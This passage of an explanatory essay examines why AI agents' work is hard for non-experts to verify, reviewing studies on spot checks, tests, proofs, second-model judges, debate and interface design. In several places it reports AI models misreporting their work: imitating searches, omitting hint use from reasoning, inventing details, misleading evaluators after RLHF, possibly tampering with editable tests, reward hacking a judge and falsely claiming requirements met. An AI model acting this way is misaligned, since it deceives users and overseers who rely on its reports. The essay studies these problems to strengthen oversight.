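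OpenAI found no sign, however, that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so a long derivation that the model can't do without writing it down should still be visible. But the model may not need to write anything down to decide to use somebody's password or trust a dubious page, so the absence of such a decision from the text is weak evidence that the model didn't make it. An open admission is much stronger evidence. If the model writes in its reasoning that it couldn't open a file and guessed the contents, the user has good reason to distrust the result.

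### Tested causes and conjectures

The clearest known cause of a false report is a training bug that led GPT-5.1 to imitate searches. But OpenAI based this diagnosis on its knowledge of the training, which outsiders can't examine.

Chen and colleagues tested a related cause by training models in settings where they could score well by exploiting a hint. According to Young, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. A reward that depends only on the outcome doesn't encourage a model to disclose how it reached its answer. Young hypothesizes that such rewards also explain why models leave things out of their answers that they mention in their reasoning, since a reference to a leaked answer key might look suspicious, but he didn't train any models to test this.

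Reward for guessing is a plausible cause of o3's factual errors. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also made more things up. If the published rates are shares of all the questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers per hundred and 17 more wrong ones. A score that counts only right answers would rise by 12 points. A score that also subtracts a point for each wrong answer would fall by 5. Training with the first kind of score would favor o3's behavior and training with the second would discourage it. OpenAI hasn't said which kind it used. (The smaller o4-mini made things up 48 percent of the time, Slashdot reports.)

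A simpler explanation for the imaginary laptop may be that o3 was imitating the human-written text it learned from. A person who reports having tested a number may well have used a laptop, and with no tool or real event to describe, o3 may have written what such a person would. This conjecture would account for false details that gained the model nothing. Training could also produce such claims if the people or programs that scored the answers couldn't tell a real test from an invented one.

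The experiment on search depth directly tested whether a model's citations support its claims less well when it makes more tool calls, though it covered only two models. The proposed explanation, that a model confuses facts from different pages when it has too many to combine, is still a hypothesis. Rao and colleagues' suggestion that models invent links by blending the addresses of pages they have retrieved is also still a hypothesis.

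The cause of Astra's less informative reasoning is also unsettled. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's new design does part of its reasoning without putting it into words, which alarmed safety researchers. OpenAI's researchers replied that the company had limited the use of this design. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it doesn't say the same about the shorter and emptier reasoning. It is also fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it in training. It did find a correlation, as Astra's control over its reasoning grew along with its ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

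## Why independent work is harder for non-experts to check

When a model's account of its work may be wrong, the user has to judge the work itself. Ethan Mollick's *On Working with Wizards* (One Useful Thing, September 2025) is the clearest popular statement of the argument that a model's independence makes its work harder to check.

Mollick gave GPT-5 Pro the first major paper of his academic career and asked it to criticize the methods, find better ones and apply them. In under ten minutes, the model found a small error involving numbers in two different tables that no one, including the peer reviewers, had noticed. Mollick confirmed the error, but not how the model had found it or whether it had done the other things it claimed. He said such systems become more opaque as they become more competent, and compared them to wizards because the user makes a vague request, receives an impressive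 result and has no part in what happens in between.

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent working alone makes many choices that the user never sees.
2. It may use an unfamiliar method, which the user can't compare with the usual procedure.
3. Judging the result takes knowledge that a non-expert lacks.
4. As errors become rarer and more plausible, people look less carefully.

If the premises hold, greater independence makes the work harder for a non-expert to check, but not necessarily worse. Mollick, an expert in all three tasks he described, found no factual errors in the results.

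### Thirty unseen steps

Suppose a job takes 30 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that every step is right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent, so about one job in four goes wrong. Someone who watched a single step would see a mistake only 1 percent of the time. For 95 percent of jobs to succeed, each step would have to be about 99.83 percent reliable.

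Real users leave most of these steps to the agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Experts delegated longer stretches of work than novices, with about 12 actions per prompt compared with five, so unseen steps alone can't explain why non-experts have more trouble checking the work.

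The 74 percent also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. The chance of a correct result rises to 86 percent if the agent catches and repairs half its mistakes, and to 94 percent if it repairs four fifths of them. Agents do correct themselves; Claude, for example, twice fixed a spreadsheet for Mollick without being asked.

How well this works depends on the kind of mistake. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and rented processors for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, most of whom had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. One agent fixed four servers that kept crashing and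 spotted a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its main finding.

The agents were much worse at recovering from a poor choice of direction. One had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Their own automated reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

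A badly chosen research direction affects everything that follows but, unlike a crashed server, produces no error message. Self-correction therefore works best as an objection to the first premise for the mistakes that are easiest to notice. The steps are also no longer independent after such a choice. If mistakes cluster in this way, fewer than one job in four will contain any, but the jobs that do will contain several.

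The product also hides some steps that it could show. A commenter on Mollick's essay watches Claude Code's tool calls as they happen and interrupts when it goes wrong, for example when it summarizes its progress instead of making a failing test pass. But the commenter has to know that the failing test matters. Mollick writes that even if he could see every step, he would need to be an expert in several fields to follow them.

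### Methods the user does not know

A shop manager who has made sales forecasts by hand can check an agent's forecast step by step if the agent uses the same procedure. The manager can see whether the forecast covers the right months and leaves out returned goods. If the agent builds an unfamiliar statistical model instead, the manager has nothing to compare it with.

The agents' two research papers were difficult even for specialists. The researchers who wrote the original studies graded them and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand." He also found the writing "dense and heavily hedged," although the research team had already asked the agents for a more readable version. Viet Nguyen objected that his agent had tested a few signals inside a model without success and then concluded that no useful signal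 existed.

These judges knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been unusually severe. Two papers are also a tiny sample. But Nguyen's objection would be just as good if a person had written the paper.

Users can often check a result without knowing how the model got it, though. If a model claims to have found two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them. The method then matters only if the model might have done something without permission, such as using somebody else's password.

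Other results can be checked only by examining the method. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked people to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, which was stated in the instructions. When the researchers simply gave these instructions to an agent, it made up a substitute for the missing information, then predicted that substitute from the same data it had used to create it.

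For example, the agent might mark everyone who sends few messages and attends few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict who has left from those same counts. The model scores above 90 percent by reproducing the agent's rule, but the result provides no information about who really leaves. Of the 20 notebooks participants submitted, 15 presented a trained model, and 11 of those had this flaw. A user who looked only at the score would have thought the work was excellent.

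Individual numbers can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by nine research agents and finds that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. Suppose a paper reports 83 percent accuracy for a new method when the old method got that score. A reader who searches the agent's files for "83" will find it and may be satisfied. To catch the error, the reader has to trace the number back to the experiment that produced it. Most of the claims that the study's software couldn't confirm were traceable, so failing to trace a number doesn't prove that it's wrong.

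### Correct, readable and convincing

Two studies from 2024 found that training can affect how easily people follow or judge a model's answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training a model only to get answers right made its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a model to write both correct solutions that a smaller checker model would accept and wrong solutions that would fool it, and trained the checker to tell the two apart.

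As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the solutions meant to help the checker and less accurate at judging those meant to fool it. A style that persuades a small model therefore also affects how accurately people judge solutions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied models trained on an imperfect reward that stood in for human approval. The models learned to persuade evaluators with limited time, even when the answers were wrong. When a further experiment rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators often said they were unsure because the reward didn't encourage good explanations.

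Both studies used now-old models, and their evaluators judged answers rather than long tasks done with tools. The results still help explain why more capable models aren't automatically easier to check. Training that rewards approval can produce convincing mistakes, and training that rewards correctness can produce right answers that people can't confirm. The newer findings on agents' papers and on GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning fit the second pattern, but nobody has established that the same kind of training caused them.

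### Which results are easy to check

Checking work is often much easier than doing it, and in those cases a non-expert can delegate safely. The table sorts some tasks by how a non-expert could check the result.

| Result | Check | Effort compared with doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a large number | Multiply them | Far less |
| A remark located in a podcast | Listen to that passage | Far less |
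| The cheapest flight | Confirm the price, then search for a cheaper one | Little for the price, much for "cheapest" |
| A survey of all research on a drug | Read the sources, then look for missing ones | About the same, or more |
| A forecast of summer energy use | Examine the data and method, or wait for autumn | Often too much for a non-expert |

A user can usually check that something exists by looking at it. Checking that nothing is missing or that nothing better exists is much harder, because the user may have to repeat the search. Many requests involve both checks. A user who asks for the cheapest flight can easily confirm the price of the one the model finds, but will find it harder to confirm that no other flight costs less.

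Some flaws in a program are hard for non-experts to spot. Anyone can open a new booking page and see whether it accepts a booking, but few people can tell whether it will fail when two customers book the last room at the same moment, or whether it exposes customers' card numbers.

Mollick found the same range in his own work. Checking the details sometimes took far less time than doing the work and sometimes far more, and he wrote that some of the AI's work was too sophisticated to check at all. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, expert grading took days for each review, so they could include only two papers. The objection that checking work is easier than producing it therefore holds for results with a simple, complete test, but many of the jobs people now give agents have no such test.

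### Experts and non-experts compared

Few studies compare experts with non-experts on the same agent's work. In the closest one, by Ma and colleagues, 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists had 30 minutes to do the same data-science task with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Experts more often split the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and directed the agent, but this care left their notebooks less complete. Novices more often copied the agent's output, let it make important decisions and reviewed the result superficially. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to hand in an invalid solution. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better.

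The task favored experts by design, because the agent's usual solution contained a flaw that takes some knowledge of data science to recognize. Job applicants originally had several days to complete it, so the 30-minute limit may also have led participants to skip checks they would normally make. Participants directed the agent themselves, so they judged different notebooks. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers also had everyone assess the same notebook without AI, but the study had 20 participants, and Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

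Anthropic's data on Claude Code cover far more people, but they measure whether sessions succeeded, not how users checked the work. Another model read each transcript to rate the user's expertise and judge how the session ended. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed solid evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | More experienced users |
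|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all others) |

Part of this gap may come from how Anthropic measured it. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, so a user who asks for tests will seem more expert and will also leave more evidence of success. The comparison is still useful because expertise meant knowledge of the task. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly how the accounts should balance has the relevant expertise. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30 percent of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26 percent. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough.

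Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in its output, experts caught 44 percent of them and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. In a test reported in *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with doctoral-level knowledge checked claims from AI-written research reports without knowing that the researchers had altered some of them. The paper describes expert verification as unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes older trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and training helped little.

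The third premise is therefore right that knowledge helps, but it may overstate the gap between experts and non-experts. If an expert catches fewer than half the errors, a non-expert can't do much worse. An expert's approval may also give a false sense of security.

### Looking less

Checking becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer, because a larger share of the reviewer's objections are false alarms. If 25 of 100 results are wrong, a reviewer who performs like the experts in the *EduPanel* test will catch 11 of the errors and raise about eight false alarms. If only two are wrong, the same reviewer will catch about one and raise ten false alarms, so most of the objections will waste time.

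In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least sometimes, for instance by comparing it with other online sources. We can't tell from this figure how carefully they check or how often they find mistakes, and the team notes that there is little research on how people check in everyday settings.

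In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In an experiment, however, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

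The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automatic checker, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Approving a command is also a different task from judging a finished result. The drop during a session is harder to dismiss, because the same conditions applied throughout.

People checked plans more carefully, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent will do for the user, while someone who doesn't program may not understand a command. Users may also reject a good plan because they want something else, so the two rejection rates don't measure only attention.

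Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more often. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), new users let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

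This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked (32 percent of interruptions). But they also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent), which takes no special knowledge to notice. In separate data from programmers' own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, where there are more choices to check.

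### More code than reviewers can read

Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of attention, even among professionals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called for AI to double their output. After ten months, each developer was producing about twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) as before. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

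| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code than before, even though the percentages fell. If the shares and the growth in volume cover the same period, the number of changes with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

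Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence so far that people can review less without an immediate loss of quality, though the automated reviews may have caught some of what people missed. However, a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. They claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

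### Fewer errors, fewer caught

A user may be better off with a more reliable agent even if they catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose an older model gets 20 of 100 jobs wrong and the user catches half the errors, so ten remain. A newer model gets four wrong and the user catches only one in ten, so an average of 3.6 remain. The user ends up with less than half as many bad results and spends less time checking.

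As with overstepping, more delegation can cancel out a lower rate. With 300 jobs instead of 100, the newer model leaves 10.8 errors, slightly more than the old one did.

A non-expert will also find it hard to judge whether the agent is reliable enough. In the example, the newer model gets 4 percent of jobs wrong, but the user notices an error in only 0.4 percent. Going by experience, the user will underestimate the error rate by a factor of ten, while an expert who caught half the errors would underestimate it by a factor of two. The non-expert may well be better off with a model that makes fewer errors, but will find it hard to know whether that is so.

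Mollick proposes provisional trust, in which users ask whether a result is useful enough for their purpose instead of whether it is completely correct. This is sensible when users soon notice mistakes and the mistakes do little harm, as when a navigation app sends a driver into a dead end. It is harder to apply to an analysis whose errors may never become obvious.

### Cheap production and costly verification

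*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result doesn't fall with it, because experts are scarce and it can take a long time to learn whether a decision was right. As the gap between the two costs widens, companies have more incentive to use results that nobody has checked.

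Suppose a company has an agent write a report for $2, and an expert would charge $300 to check it. If the report has a 4 percent chance of containing an error that would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $200. Even a perfect check would cost more than it saves, and an expert who catches 44 percent of errors would save only $88 on average, so the company will use the report unchecked. If its customers would bear the $5,000 loss, the company has even less reason to pay for the check.

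Costs at the company He and colleagues studied only partly fit this. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and AI spending per change rose more than tenfold, so by that measure production became more expensive. But AI spending in April 2026 was still only about $19 per change, which is little compared with the cost of a developer's time, and reviewers still couldn't keep up.

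Catalini and his colleagues also argue that people adopted chatbots and image generators early because the output was easy to check. This is convincing for images, which a user can judge at a glance, but less so for chatbots, whose weak citations can look sound until someone reads the cited page.

The longest-term worry is where future experts will come from. Murray explains in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that people learn to check work by doing junior jobs, which AI is beginning to take over. The paper cites research finding that employment among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by about 16 percent. Mollick adds that individuals lose a chance to develop their judgment each time they hand over a task. The employment figure doesn't measure checking skill, and some people may learn by studying what an agent produces. But in the experiment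 by Ma and colleagues, greater involvement was associated with better understanding, so users may learn less the more they delegate.

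## What makes the work easier to check

A non-expert who can't judge a whole report can still check parts of it, test the result or get a second opinion. These methods establish different things, and several can make users more confident without making their judgments more accurate.

### Spot checks

Suppose that 5 percent of the claims in a long report are wrong and that the errors are independent. A user who checks ten claims at random has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one error. The user would have to check 59 claims to raise that chance to 95 percent. Ten checks without an error are therefore weak evidence of quality. Even if 26 percent of the claims were wrong, ten checks would find no error about one time in 20.

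Random checks are better at exposing a high error rate than at finding a single mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1/J chance of failing. This holds whatever the model does, because the pick is unpredictable. But if the schedule breaks only one of 200 requirements, 59 random checks will find the problem just 30 percent of the time.

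Every extra check also gives the user another chance to make a mistake. Someone who wrongly objects to 2 percent of true claims and checks 59 claims in each report will raise at least one false alarm in 70 percent of flawless reports.

Checking the claims that the conclusion depends on is usually better than checking a random sample. Suppose a report makes 60 claims, its conclusion depends on five of them, and one of those five is wrong. A random sample of ten will include the wrong claim one time in six. Checking the five will find it every time, with half as many checks, as long as the user can recognize the error. To identify these five, the user can ask whether the conclusion would still hold if a given claim were false. A non-expert may misjudge this, so a few random checks are worth adding. Neither method will find a study that the report should have mentioned but didn't.

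People don't necessarily check the claims that matter most. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people review the work of an agent that browses the web. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

### Recalculation, tests and proofs

A user who can check a result independently doesn't need to trust the model that produced it, and checking can take much less computation than the original work. For example, suppose a model claims that C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. In Freivalds' check, the user picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list and A by the result, and compares this with C times the list. If C is wrong, the two will differ at least half the time, so five rounds with new random lists leave at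 most about a 3 percent chance of missing the error.

Rerunning an agent's script can't show that the inputs were right. If the agent used electricity figures when the user meant all energy, the script will give the same wrong forecast every time.

Tests are most useful if someone other than the agent writes them before the work starts and keeps some where the agent can't access them, since an agent may tamper with a test it can edit. This doesn't always take technical skill. An accountant who can't program could hold back 20 old invoices with known totals and run the agent's program on them. If the program gets all 20 right, it handles invoices of those kinds, but it may still fail on other kinds.

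*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a passed test can mislead people. In the experiment, 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Every function had to pass a set of basic checks, and the researchers warned participants that these didn't cover every requirement. In a third of the tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the checks missed.

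Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a check failed and a comment pointed to the problem, they readily saw that the code was faulty. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

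A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Feedback may have helped more. Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions actually performed.

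Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and definitions. If the proof assistant works correctly and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem holds no matter who wrote the proof, and the user doesn't have to understand the steps.

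But the theorem may not be the one the user needed. Suppose a hotel wants proof that its booking program never gives the same room to two guests at once. The agent proves that no two bookings have the same room and the same arrival date. The proof assistant accepts the proof, but the program could still give a room to one guest arriving on Monday for three nights and to another arriving on Tuesday. Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal theorem may fail to match the original claim in this way. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert can review it fairly quickly, but a non-expert may not be able to read it. Most of the work people delegate, such as a market survey or a legal summary, has no formal statement to prove.

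### A second model as reviewer

Another model can review a long report in minutes, but its approval is weak evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report. In one test of this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge then accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

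Models from 2026 have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would be right about 98 percent of the time. The actual vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

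The group expresses this as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models, ρ was 0.56, so they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a ρ of 0.21 and provided as much as 3.5 independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong key. Even so, approval from three leading models provides much less information than three independent opinions. Catalini, whom Murray interviewed about companies that use AI to check AI, calls the result a false sense of confidence.

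A reviewer is more useful when it raises a specific objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether stronger ones had solved coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

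No people judged these answers, but a person could use a critique in the same way. If a critic says a program fails on a particular input, the user can run the program on that input and see whether the critic is right, so the critic doesn't have to be reliable. The user can't check the critic's approval this way, because approval doesn't identify an input to test.

### Debate before a non-expert judge

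In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The idea depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, especially when the debaters were optimized to persuade.

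Part of that gain may have come from the evidence the debaters quoted, since the judges had no other access to the text. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let judges see everything, debate didn't consistently outperform having the judges answer directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports mostly negative findings from a 2024 study in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code. That study most closely matches the case of a non-expert checking an agent's program.

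Results from 2026 are somewhat more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects outside their expertise. About half the judges in each experiment started with a false general belief about the subject.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
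| Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Exchange with one copy defending an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with judges' votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Guessing between two answers would be right 50 percent of the time, so a single judge who had read a debate did only moderately better than chance. The two single-judge groups also started from different levels and finished nine points apart. Judging by the percentages, they had only about 90 and 80 members, too few to rule out luck as the reason for that gap. Judges' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made only 28 percent of the judgments.

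Results with models as judges were mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Models can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In early experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic won by writing at length, because the judge favored long answers.

In a debate, a false answer gets as much space and as skilled an advocate as a true one, so I would not rely on a debate to settle a question for a non-expert. Debates are better for identifying the points in dispute, which the user can then check.

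### Plans, logs and explanations

Most agents run from start to finish, and users inspect only the final result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). Products could make checking easier by asking users to approve a plan, making the action log more readable, putting quotations beside claims, or stating what the agent is unsure of.

Approving a plan lets a user correct a misunderstanding before the work begins, but it can't cover choices that come up later. In one task from the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people could edit the agent's plan for comparing the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts still ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

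Users may catch more errors if they take part during the work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that, in a study with 16 participants, people who could inspect and change each step found errors that a review at the end would have missed. Many users won't take the time to do this. Only 30.8 percent of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) review an agent's changes step by step, and several of those interviewed skip the reasoning because there is too much of it.

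A better layout can make review faster, but it hasn't clearly made reviewers more accurate. On one task in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), nobody who reviewed the agent's work in a chat log found the error, compared with two of six who saw it as a workflow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of the log in their second study, which had 12 participants. People recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with linked citations, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

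The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a full interface and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so accuracy rose only because they mistakenly rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. They also found errors faster with it, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The green check marks beside requirements may have contributed to this higher confidence, since they appeared even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement.

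Explanations can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not verify the answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. By contrast, *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent in a narrow rating task. Persuasion alone could explain both results, because an explanation that only persuades will still raise accuracy if the model is usually right.

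Evidence seems to help people check an AI's work more than the AI's explanations do. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. When it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust was more appropriate. This is a reason to put quotations beside claims. A quotation saves the user from searching a long page, and ordinary software can confirm that the words appear there. But the user still has to read it, and may not. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more made less use of the evidence. A quotation also doesn't show whether the page is reliable or whether the next paragraph retracts the quoted statement.

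The finding by Jain and colleagues is also a reason not to show a confidence score on its own. A statement such as "I found no youth price and assumed it was half the adult price" is more useful, because the user can look up the price.

### Fifteen minutes with a 20-source report

In this invented case, a tenant asks an agent whether her landlord may keep her $1,800 deposit. The agent's report cites 20 sources and concludes that he must return all of it because he sent his list of damages 41 days after she moved out and the law allows 30.

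Spending 45 seconds on each source would take the full 15 minutes and show little more than that the pages exist and are on topic. The tenant instead spends two minutes picking out the claims the conclusion depends on and 11 minutes checking them.

| Claim | Check | Minutes | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord took 41 days | Compare the dates on her own papers | 2 | Correct: March 1 to April 11 |
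| The law allows 30 days | Find the statute on the legislature's website | 4 | Correct |
| The 30 days start when she moves out | Read the sentences around the one quoted | 3 | Wrong: they start when he receives her new address in writing |
| A late list costs him the whole deposit | Read the section on penalties | 2 | Correct as written, but courts may have made exceptions |

She emailed her new address on March 20, and the landlord's list arrived 22 days later. The report's argument therefore fails, and she found this out without legal training. In the last two minutes, she asks a model from another company for the landlord's best argument, without showing it the report. The model's answer is that he could deduct unpaid rent, but she owes none.

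A lawyer would have to settle the remaining questions. She had also texted the landlord her new address in February, and if that counts as written notice, he missed the deadline after all. The lawyer would also know whether courts enforce the penalty strictly and whether a local rule missing from the report changes the answer. Even if all four claims had been correct, she would have needed to ask these questions before relying on the report in court. But she can now bring the lawyer a few short questions instead of 20 sources.

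With a medical report, she could use the 15 minutes to check whether the main trial exists, tested her drug at her dose, and included people her age. A doctor or pharmacist would have to judge whether the result applies to someone with her other illnesses and medicines, and whether the report left out trials with different results.
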